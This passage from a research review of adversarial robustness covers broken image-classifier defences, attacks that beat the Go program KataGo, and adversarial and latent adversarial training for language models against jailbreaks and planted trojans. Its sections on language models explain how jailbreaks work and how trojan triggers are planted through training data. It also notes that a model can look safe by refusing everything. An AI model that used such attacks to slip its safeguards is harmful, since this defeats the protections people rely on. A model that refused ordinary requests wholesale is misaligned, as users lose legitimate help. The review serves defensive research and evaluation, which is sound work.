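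Wu and colleagues also tested an attack that takes the defence into account. On another robust network, this attack lowered the defended accuracy from 66.38% to 65.78%, still above the undefended network's 63.17%. Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, tested the same network with a stronger attack, which targeted a shortened version of the defence and averaged over its random starting points. On 1,000 images, accuracy was 59.2% with or without the defence. On a second network, the defence lowered accuracy from 63.0% to 61.0%. The defence also made classification 46 times slower.

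### Newer methods based on fragility

Several later detectors measure how easily an image changes class. According to Morimoto and colleagues, some count the steps a further attack needs, and others measure the size of the change. After a separate detector has flagged an image, their own method attacks it again until the class changes, then returns the new class as the corrected label.

If the detector flags a clean image that the network had classified correctly, this procedure always produces an error, because it changes the answer. Morimoto and colleagues acknowledge that the method has difficulty with examples that lie far from the boundary, and with attacks that push an image towards a class to which the network had assigned a low probability.

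Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, But Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, test fragility by covering parts of the image. They slide a small dark square across it and classify the image at each position. Their score is the average entropy of the predictions:

$$H=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(-\sum_{j=1}^{K}p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}\right)$$

where n is the number of positions and p_ij is the probability of class j with the square at position i. The score is zero if the network stays completely certain and about 3.3 if it always considers ten classes equally likely. Adversarial examples tended to score higher than clean images, so the detector flags high scores. On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was above 62% in most cases and reached 96.5% in the best. With equal numbers of clean and attacked images, guessing would give 50%, so the lower figure is weak.

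The published tests of these two methods used existing attacks, nine for the occlusion detector and up to seven for the label correction. They don't show what would happen if an attacker also kept the entropy low under occlusion, or moved the image further past the boundary. Hedge Defense did well against a similar set of attacks but lost its gain once attackers took the defence into account.

### Dummy classes

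Wang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *New Paradigm of Adversarial Training*, add a "dummy" class for each real class to hold attacked images, so a CIFAR-10 network has 20 outputs instead of 10. If the network predicts "dummy cat", the system treats the image as a possible attack and reports "cat".

The DUCAT paper argues that ordinary adversarial training is too strict in requiring the network to give every attacked image its original label. Networks trained with four different methods tended to fail on the same images. DUCAT labels a clean cat image as 75% cat and 25% "dummy cat", and an attacked one as entirely dummy cat. When clean images were instead labelled entirely as their real class, the network was very accurate under the ten-step PGD attack used in training, but its accuracy collapsed under AutoAttack.

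With the mixed labels, DUCAT raised the clean accuracy of a PGD-trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 from 82.92% to 88.81% and its accuracy under AutoAttack from 46.74% to 58.61%.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy-Aware Weighted Attack (DAWA)*, found that DUCAT's gain in robustness came from a mismatch between the attack and the defence. A conventional attack lowers the score of the true class, and DUCAT trains the model so that the image then moves most easily into the dummy class. The image moves from "cat" to "dummy cat", which the system still reports as "cat". Yu and colleagues designed an attack that lowers both scores, concentrating on whichever is higher. The table compares their results with those from the original paper, in per cent. Consistency training encourages similar predictions on attacked versions of two edits of the same image.

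| Dataset | Training method | Without dummy classes, AutoAttack | With dummy classes, AutoAttack | With dummy classes, new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | PGD | 46.74 | 58.61 | 29.52 |
| CIFAR-10 | MART | 46.70 | 50.18 | 39.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | Consistency | 47.72 | 57.18 | 31.32 |
| CIFAR-100 | PGD | 25.02 | 25.20 | 10.55 |
| CIFAR-100 | MART | 25.00 | 27.44 | 17.33 |
| CIFAR-100 | Consistency | 25.39 | 25.66 | 14.21 |

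In every row, dummy classes left the network less robust than the same training without them. For PGD on CIFAR-10, they raised clean accuracy by 6 points and lowered robust accuracy by about 17 points, which is an ordinary trade-off. The new attack reduced accuracy more than AutoAttack did, using only three steps.

In their original threat model, Wang and colleagues assumed that the attacker knows the network's parameters but not which dummy class belongs to which real one, because that mapping is not part of the network. They accepted that an attacker could work out the mapping by sending images to the system. Carlini and colleagues recommend assuming that the attacker knows more than this.

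The evaluation included one attack meant to avoid the dummy classes by pushing each image towards a randomly chosen class. It was intended as a stronger test than ordinary PGD but was weaker, leaving accuracy at 70.23% compared with 65.10% under PGD.

### Adaptive re-tests

Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, bypassed ten early detectors. Each detector relied on a property that seemed to distinguish adversarial examples from natural images, but Carlini and Wagner concluded that these properties weren't intrinsic to adversarial examples. Many of the detectors missed attacks even when the attacker didn't know a detector was present.

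Researchers then began to test their own defences with adaptive attacks, but these attacks were often too weak. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020), Tramèr, Carlini, Brendel and Mądry broke thirteen defences, most of which their inventors had already tested this way. Researchers have little reason to keep attacking their own defence after the first few attempts fail, so a re-test by others is stronger evidence.

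Croce and colleagues re-tested nine defences that do extra optimisation while classifying each image. Some alter the image to remove a suspected perturbation, and others adjust the network's internal values. The table gives CIFAR-10 accuracies in per cent. The ℓ∞ budget is 8/255, except for the defence that corrects internal values, where it is 2/255.

| What the defence does | Originally reported | Re-tested | Network without the defence | Slowdown |
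|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adds a neural-ODE block | 57.76 | 52.2 | 53.9 | 2× |
| Corrects internal values | 34.5 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 59× |
| Counter-attacks all classes (Hedge Defense) | 65.70 | 61.0 | 63.0 | 46× |
| Raises confidence in the current answer | 79.2 | 66.6 | 66.6 | 8× |
| Makes predictions on edited copies agree | 51.02 | 3.7 | 0.0 | 518× |
| Alters the image using a learned objective | 65.07 | 12.6 | 7.7 | 4× |
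| Lowers a detector's suspicion | 52.65 | 43.8 | 49.3 | 40× |
| Restores structure shared by edited copies | 63.83 | 58.4 | 59.4 | 407× |
| Removes noise with a generative model | 69.71 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 176× |

The 34.5% comes from Croce and colleagues' reproduction of the original test, whereas the inventors had reported 50%. Four of the nine defences made an already robust network less robust. Only the generative model added much robustness, and it started from a network that had none.

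The defence that raises the network's confidence in its current answer couldn't have worked even in principle. If the network classifies an input as "dog", making it more confident in that label doesn't correct anything. The defence only flattens the loss, which is a form of gradient masking. An attack that used only the network's final answer was equally effective with and without the defence.

A default in AutoAttack had also misled several of the inventors. They ran AutoAttack on the network alone, then passed the resulting images through the full defence. AutoAttack returns the original image when it fails, which happens often on a robust network, so many of the "attacked" images in these tests were clean. For the neural-ODE defence, this test gave 60.9% accuracy on 1,000 images. When Croce and colleagues replaced the originals with the highest-loss images from the failed attacks, accuracy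 fell to 52.2%.

They recommend checking that an adaptive attack does at least as well as one that ignores the defence. If it does worse, the adaptive attack is faulty. The original tests of two of the nine defences already showed this sign of a faulty attack.

### Diffusion purification

Removing noise with a generative model, now usually a diffusion model, has since become the most actively studied of these approaches. The system adds random noise to the incoming image to mask any perturbation, removes the noise with the diffusion model, and classifies the result. More noise hides more of the perturbation but also more of the image, and too much may cause the diffusion model to produce an image of a different class, such as a dog instead of a cat.

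In *NADD*, Nguyen, Ta and colleagues (2026) add more noise than earlier systems and correct the image as they remove the noise. The correction keeps the result close enough to the input image to preserve the subject, but far enough from it that the perturbation does not survive. On ImageNet, at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, they report 44.23% accuracy under AutoAttack, 2.07 percentage points above the best earlier purification method. The method takes 1.08 seconds per image, compared with 47 seconds for a leading earlier system.

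They also call this a record for adversarial training, but Huang and colleagues' adversarially trained network reached 56.42% at the same budget with only one pass per image.

Attacks on purification must account for its many steps and its randomness. In the original evaluation of the generative defence in the table above, gradients were calculated as if purification left the image unchanged. Croce and colleagues instead followed the gradient through every denoising step and averaged it over 200 random draws, which cut accuracy from 69.71% to 33.7%. They also warn that AutoAttack was not designed for defences that optimise or add randomness while classifying.

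That warning matters for the newer system by Nguyen and colleagues, which uses a faster diffusion model that lets an attacker follow the full gradient. They say their gains don't depend on obscuring the gradient, but they also conjecture that more noise helps by misleading attacks that rely on the diffusion model's estimates. If so, an attack that averaged over more random draws could remove part of the gain.

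### From a robust detector to a robust classifier

Re-testing each new detector takes time, and Tramèr offers a quicker check. Given any detector that is robust at distance ε, he shows how to build a classifier that is robust at distance ε/2, with at least the same accuracy. The classifier works as follows:

1. Run the detector on the incoming image. If it accepts the image, return its answer.
2. If it rejects the image, search all the points within ε/2 for one that it accepts.
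3. Return the detector's answer at that point. If there is no such point, guess.

To see why this works, suppose the detector is robust on an original image x, and an attacker moves x by at most ε/2. If the detector accepts the altered image, its answer is correct because the image is within ε of x. If it rejects the altered image, the search must succeed, because x itself is accepted and lies within ε/2. If the search finds a different accepted image first, that image is within ε/2 of the altered image and therefore within ε of x, so the detector's answer on it is also correct.

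For example, suppose that images lie on a line, the original is at 0 and the detector is robust up to a distance of 1. It accepts points between −0.1 and 0.1 as cats and rejects everything else up to a distance of 1. An attacker moves the image to 0.4, and the detector rejects it. The classifier searches all points within 0.5 of the moved image, from −0.1 to 0.9. The detector either rejects these points or accepts them as cats, so the classifier outputs "cat". Error-correcting codes use the same principle, since a code that can detect a certain number of errors can correct half as many.

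Nobody can carry out the search exactly for a deep network in a reasonable time, so the proof doesn't give developers a usable classifier. But the search needs no additional training data, so any limit on a classifier's robustness that comes from too little data, such as the one Schmidt and colleagues proved, also applies to detectors at twice the distance.

Tramèr used the result to examine 14 published detectors. For each, he compared the accuracy claimed at ε, with rejection allowed, to the accuracy of the best known classifier at ε/2. The table gives some of the comparisons, in per cent.

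| Dataset | Detector's budget | Accuracy with rejection, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | ℓ2, 8.9 | 74 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ2, 2.9 | 75 | 30 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 4/255 | 96 | 85 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66 | 79 |
| CIFAR-10 | ℓ∞, 26/255 | 80 | 44 |
| ImageNet | ℓ∞, 10/255 | 76 | 30 |

Twelve of the 14 claims implied a classifier more robust than any then known, though none of the papers reported such a breakthrough. The MNIST claim can't be right, because its perturbation budget is larger than the average distance between a digit and the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often substitute a different digit. Later progress hasn't made the 96% claim plausible either, since the leading CIFAR-10 network on RobustBench classifies only 93.68% of clean images correctly.

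Concluding that a claimed breakthrough is probably wrong also requires assuming that unlimited computing time during classification wouldn't make networks much more robust. Tramèr argues that data is the tighter limit, but he doesn't prove it. Re-tests of test-time defences give his view some support, since defences that slowed classification by up to 518 times added little or no robustness. However, those defences used only approximate searches, and an exact search might do better.

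Passing the check doesn't show that a detector's claim is true, either. The 66% claim at 8/255 passes, but so would any false claim that was low enough. DUCAT's 58.61% was also well below the best results of its time, so the number itself was no reason for suspicion.

Tramèr also proves the reverse: a classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an image if the classifier assigns a different class to any point within ε/2 of it. This is an idealised form of counter-attack detection, with an exact search in place of gradient steps. To fool it, an attacker would need an image within ε of the original for which every point within ε/2 gets the same wrong class. No such image exists, because some of those points are also within ε/2 of the original, where the classifier is correct.

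This result can be used to estimate how much a detector could gain. Wang and colleagues report that a PGD-trained ResNet-18 has 63.90% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255 and 46.74% at 8/255. If these figures were exact, the ideal detector built from that network would have a robust accuracy with rejection of 63.90% at 8/255, a gain of 17 points. Its clean accuracy would fall from 82.92% to 63.90%, because it would also reject clean images that lie too close to a boundary. Tramèr's summary that rejection helps "not much" is therefore somewhat too harsh where rejecting a fifth of clean images is acceptable.

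Certified systems come close to this limit in practice. The best certified CIFAR-10 classifier in his comparison had 39% accuracy at 4/255, and a certified detector had 37% accuracy with rejection at 8/255. With both budgets doubled, the accuracies were 33% and 32%. Unlike the ideal detector, the certified one runs efficiently.

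## Tests on Go programs and language models

The tests on images limit an attacker to a stated set of changes, usually those within a norm budget. A Go player can make any legal move, and someone using a language model can type anything, so there is no budget at which to measure robust accuracy. Researchers have to define a successful attack on these systems in other ways.

### Attacks on Go programs

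Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing stones and capture each other's groups by surrounding them. KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, uses a neural network to judge positions and a search to look ahead. It plays better with more search steps per move, known as visits, and 64 visits are enough for it to outplay people.

An earlier team nevertheless trained an attacker that beat a 2022 version of KataGo in 97% of games at 4,096 visits. The attacker generally plays so badly that amateurs beat it. It beats KataGo with the cyclic attack, in which it gets KataGo to form a ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. People can copy the attack, and a novice can easily learn to defend against it.

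Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They considered Go a favourable case, because the program is far stronger than any person, each turn allows only a limited number of moves, and a move that defeats the attacker is also a good move. Without a norm, they used three definitions of robustness:

- the program doesn't make game-losing blunders that a person would avoid;
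- training an attacker that beats it takes a lot of computation;
- the program can overcome its weaknesses by searching more during the game.

Each defence was tested by training new attackers against a frozen copy of the defended program. An attacker plays many games against the copy and learns only from its own moves. It can run the copy's network to predict replies but can't see the parameters or gradients, so it has less information than the white-box attackers in most image tests.

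KataGo's developer, David Wu, had already introduced the first defence. From December 2022, 0.08% of the games that KataGo played against itself in training started from cyclic positions, and this share later rose to a few tenths of a percent. The resulting program never lost to the original attacker.

For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between attack and defence for nine rounds. In each round, KataGo played 18% of its training games against the latest attacker and the rest against itself. They then trained the attacker further until it could beat the new version or the computing budget ran out.

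The third defence replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, with a vision transformer. The researchers trained this program from scratch and estimated that it matched top human players at 32,768 visits.

The table gives the attackers' win rates in per cent. The 27% comes from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by FAR.AI, the research institute behind the study.

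| Program | Attacker | Program's visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo 2022, no defence | Original cyclic | 4,096 | 97 |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic | 4,096 | 65 |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 27 |
| KataGo December 2023, trained on cyclic positions | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91 |
| KataGo May 2024, trained on more positions | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 56 |
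| KataGo after nine rounds | Last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 512 | 81 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Separately trained cyclic | 4,096 | 4 |
| Vision transformer | Retrained cyclic | 65,536 | 78 |

Every defended program lost to a new attacker, usually through another version of the cyclic attack. In their introduction, Tseng and colleagues report higher win rates of 92% against the first defence and 90% against the second, but these figures appear to come from games played with less search.

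The nine rounds did make KataGo harder to beat. The last attacker in the series had trained against each earlier version in turn, an advantage outsiders would lack. The separately trained attacker did not have that access, and its win rate at 4,096 visits stayed at 4% even after 1,401 GPU-days of computation.

Tseng and colleagues conclude that attackers have the advantage, partly because the attacks took little computation. The gift attacker used 6% as much computation as its victim, and the separately trained one used less than 5%. But the victim's total seems to include all the computation that made KataGo strong in the first place. Within the nine rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them. A developer can train against a known attack with little computation, but an attacker needs only one attack that the developer hasn't found.

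### Why the cyclic weakness survives

Wu's explanation, given in an online discussion of *Beyond the Board*, was that cyclic groups vary in size, in the space inside them and in the state of the groups around them, so the number of combinations is enormous. The same is true of ordinary fights between groups, but those come up often when KataGo plays itself. Cyclic groups rarely do, and what KataGo learns from ordinary fights doesn't carry over well to them. An attacker finds one or two of the resulting flaws and has no reason to look for others.

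The gift attack has a different cause. KataGo gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture. This rule almost never changes which move is best. When Wu changed the rule setting in these positions, the network's predictions stayed the same, which suggests that it had never learned when the rule matters. The consequences of the mistake appear within two or three moves, so extra search corrects it more easily than it corrects the cyclic weakness.

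The vision transformer's losses are evidence against the idea that convolutional networks cause the cyclic weakness. Even the original attacker, which had never played against a transformer, won 2.5% of its games against this one at 512 visits. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from training a program only against itself, but they didn't test another training method.

Combining convolutional and transformer layers in one network may help. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) reports that such a network reduced the original cyclic attacker's success rate from 70.44% to 23.91%. KataGo's own defence did even better against that attacker but still lost to retrained ones, so this result is weak evidence of robustness to new attacks.

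The weakness seems to have persisted. In August 2026, the former world champion Ke Jie said on a livestream that people can beat the best programs with deliberately messy play, even after giving the program a head start of nine stones, according to *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. A livestream remark is weaker evidence than a recorded series of games. In ordinary play, people still need a head start themselves. *'알파고 충격 10년' AI 넘어선 '신'의 한수…신진서, 카타고에 역전승* (강, 2026) reports that the top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, beat KataGo by two games to one in July 2026 with a two-stone advantage.

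### Adversarial training for language models

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its first layer turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Later layers transform the embeddings into further internal values, which the model uses to predict the next token. A developer can apply adversarial training to the text, the embeddings or the later internal values.

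For adversarial training on text, developers mostly collect attacks that have worked. These are often jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to produce content its safeguards are supposed to prevent. The developer trains the model to refuse such prompts while still answering ordinary ones. PGD can't search for new jailbreaks directly because it works by making small changes to the input, and tokens are discrete, so they can't be changed gradually.

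Embeddings are lists of numbers, so PGD can change them slightly. Training on the altered embeddings is called continuous adversarial training, and it takes much less compute than searching through text. The altered embeddings usually don't correspond to any real token, so it isn't obvious why resisting them should protect a model against real prompts.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) proves an upper bound on the error under attack for simplified transformers that learn linear relationships from examples in their input. The bound falls as the embedding perturbations used in training grow. It also depends on the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much the matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. The researchers added a penalty based on these values when training real language models,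 which improved the balance between resisting jailbreaks and remaining useful. This result supports using the penalty, but the bound applies to a simplified model and doesn't establish why the training works in a full-sized one.

Developers can also change how much each example counts. Zhang, Birrell and colleagues (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, propose a method called WARDEN, which in outline solves

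$$\min_\theta\;\max_{Q:\,D(Q\|P)\le\rho}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim Q}\left[\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\right]$$

Here x is the list of embeddings, y is the desired response and δ is the perturbation. P gives every training example equal weight, and Q is any other weighting whose divergence from P is at most ρ. If two attacked examples have losses of 0.5 and 2, equal weights give an average of 1.25. Weights of 0.3 and 0.7 raise it to 1.55, so training concentrates on the harder example. MART similarly gives more weight to images the model misclassifies.

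### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training, or LAT, perturbs a model's internal values after one of its later layers. In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) used it against failures that a developer doesn't know about. One example is a trojan, a behaviour that someone plants in a model by tampering with its training data and that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. A developer who doesn't know the trigger can't include it in the training inputs, but perturbing the internal values might produce the same behaviour without it.

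Split the model into its early layers, f, and its remaining layers, g. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\sum_i\max_{\|\delta_i\|\le\epsilon}L\left(g\left(f(x_i)+\delta_i\right),\,y_i\right)$$

Ordinary adversarial training would instead use g(f(x_i + δ_i)). Each training step works as follows.

1. Run the input through the early layers to get its internal values, f(x).
2. Use PGD to find a change to these values, within the budget ε, that raises the loss.
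3. Keep each changed value within the range of unperturbed values in the current batch, so that the attack doesn't push the model into an irrelevant state.
4. Run the changed values through the remaining layers and compute the loss for the original label or the desired text.
5. Update the parameters of the whole model to lower this loss.

LAT covers some internal states that no input could produce. Suppose a model copies its input x into two internal values, a and b, and gives the score 3a − 2b. For any real input, a and b are equal, so the score is x, and changing the input by 0.1 changes the score by 0.1. An attacker who can change the internal values separately can raise a by 0.1 and lower b by 0.1, which raises the score by 0.5. This broader coverage might protect the model against inputs the developer didn't think of, but some of the training goes into resisting states that never occur.

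Casper and colleagues planted eight trojans in each model and then trained it on clean data with LAT, ordinary adversarial training or random internal perturbations. They repeated this with different budgets and stopping points. For each method, they plotted the best robustness at each level of clean performance and measured the area under the curve.

The clearest results came from a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, tested on 18 attacks from a later version of Kang and colleagues' benchmark. LAT improved the area for these unseen attacks by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did. The advantage was also 68% for trojans triggered by a patch on the image, but only 1.5% for those triggered by natural features. Ordinary adversarial training made most versions of the network less robust to the unseen attacks.

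The gains on text were much smaller. For a model that detects descriptions of people being injured, LAT's advantage was 1.1% on adversarial texts written by people and 1.0% on trojans. The "ordinary" method in this experiment perturbed embeddings, so the results don't compare LAT with training on adversarial text.

They also trained Llama-2-7b-chat, a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, on a mixture of desirable and undesirable text, then tried to make it forget the undesirable text. On the BeaverTails dataset, LAT was better at removing undesirable text but worse at removing trojans. On Anthropic's dataset, LAT was better at removing trojans, and the methods performed about equally on undesirable text. With every method, some runs strengthened a trojan instead of removing it.

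These experiments support using LAT to protect image classifiers against unforeseen attacks, but the support is weaker for text. LAT also has an extra setting to tune, the layer it perturbs. Casper and colleagues tried several layers and chose the one with the best clean and robust performance. They found LAT less predictable than ordinary adversarial training, and they didn't test it against jailbreaks.

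*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later, targeted version of the attack. This version pushes the internal values towards a particular harmful behaviour, whereas the original only raises the loss.

### The difficulty of evaluation

In the Llama experiments, Casper and colleagues measured how readily the model would produce certain known texts, which is easier than measuring whether anyone could get a model to do something harmful. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial ML Problems Are Getting Harder to Solve and to Evaluate* that research on attacks and defences has become less rigorous as it has moved from images to language models. Their co-authors include Carlini and Tramèr, who broke many of the image defences. The 2026 version of the paper is titled *Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress*.

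They argue, in part, that an image attack succeeds if a small change causes a wrong answer, whereas "harmful" output from a language model has no formal definition. A prompt that asks a model to repeat a harmful passage would technically succeed, although it reveals nothing new. Attackers may also be able to retrain a model whose parameters are public. Image researchers exclude retraining from the attacks they study, since anyone who can retrain a classifier can make it inaccurate.

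Attacks are also harder to search for on language models than on images. Algorithms find stronger attacks on images than people do, but Rando and colleagues say that people still find better attacks on language models, so a developer can't run a strong automatic attack as part of training or testing.

Researchers often use another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded. Some judges count any response other than a refusal as harmful. A defence that filters outputs with a model similar to the judge can score almost perfectly while missing harmful responses that the judge also misses. A model can also appear safe by refusing everything. Companies change their models without announcing it, so other researchers may be unable to repeat a test.

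There are also reasons for optimism, several of which Rando and colleagues discuss. Newer models are generally harder to attack than older ones. Researchers might look less successful only because they have moved from an artificial problem to the real one. Preventing a jailbreak could also be easier than classifying images, because a model that must never explain how to build a bomb doesn't need to work out when the explanation would be correct.

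Rando and colleagues reply that someone can split a harmful request into harmless-looking questions, and that most models still fail under some attack. They accept that layers of filters have protected users, but warn that such systems are harder for outsiders to test. Their title overstates the case if progress includes making attacks rarer or harder to carry out. A defence that makes an attack take a week instead of a minute will stop many attackers, even if it doesn't improve the worst case.

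The Go results also complicate the advice to work on precisely defined problems. Success in Go is exactly defined and strong automatic attacks exist, yet all three defences failed. A precise definition makes such failures easy to measure, but they can still be hard to fix.

*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) studies models that rate text, such as those that rank search results or score a chatbot's answers during training. An attack on such a model aims to get a high score for text that doesn't deserve one, so its success can be measured. The paper combines several kinds of adversarial training and tests whether the protection extends to attacks not used in training, a test that earlier work on these models often left out.

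*Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) trained six defences for agents that learn by trial and error and tested each against 432 attackers, which differed only in their training settings. The strongest 5% of attackers, about 22 for each defence, overlapped little between defences, so the best settings against one were usually not the best against another. A developer who tested a new defence by reusing the attackers that were strongest against an earlier defence could therefore greatly overestimate the new one's robustness.

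They also recommend conditional value at risk, a measure between the average and the worst case. It averages an agent's results over the worst-scoring share of its runs, such as the worst 20%. If ten runs score 1 through 10, the worst 20% score 1 and 2, so the measure is 1.5.

### Which image results depend on the norm budget

Defences need to be tested against adaptive attacks even when the attacks aren't bounded by a norm. In Go, as with image detectors, a defence that stopped every known attack failed against an attack trained to beat it. For language models, Rando and colleagues report that the first evaluations of some defences overestimated how robust those defences were.

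Adversarial training protects against a narrow range of attacks in Go, as it does in image classification. Image networks trained on ℓ∞ noise are weak against small warps, and KataGo, after training on some cyclic positions, was still weak against others that people find equally easy. Wu's explanation, that the program sees too few of these positions, resembles the finding that image classifiers need many more training images to become robust. But image researchers can generate millions of extra pictures of known classes, while a Go developer first has to find the positions to train on.

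Certificates depend much more on the budget. A Lipschitz certificate guarantees that the answer won't change within a certain distance of the input, and Tramèr's conversion of a detector into a classifier searches inputs within half that distance. Neither has an obvious equivalent for a game or a conversation. LAT applies a norm budget to internal values, but Casper and colleagues say the budget's size is hard to interpret. Even a proof that covered every internal change within that budget wouldn't show which prompts were safe.

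Invariance-based examples exist because a change that is small under the norm can still change the true class. This problem doesn't arise in Go, because the rules determine who won regardless of what the position looks like. It is worse for language models, because people can disagree about whether a response is harmful even when nobody has altered the prompt.

In Go, too, a program need not play worse against ordinary opponents to resist attacks, because perfect play would also defeat every attacker. A chatbot still faces a similar trade-off between refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones that look like them.

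Robey and colleagues' criticism of cross-entropy, that it differs from the attacker's actual goal, does not apply to Go, where the attacker trains to win and the test counts wins. Automatic attacks on language models usually optimise a substitute for harmful output, such as the probability that the reply starts in a compliant way. An attack can achieve this without producing anything harmful, or miss a harmful response that starts differently. A failed automatic attack is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a language model than a failed PGD attack is for an image classifier.
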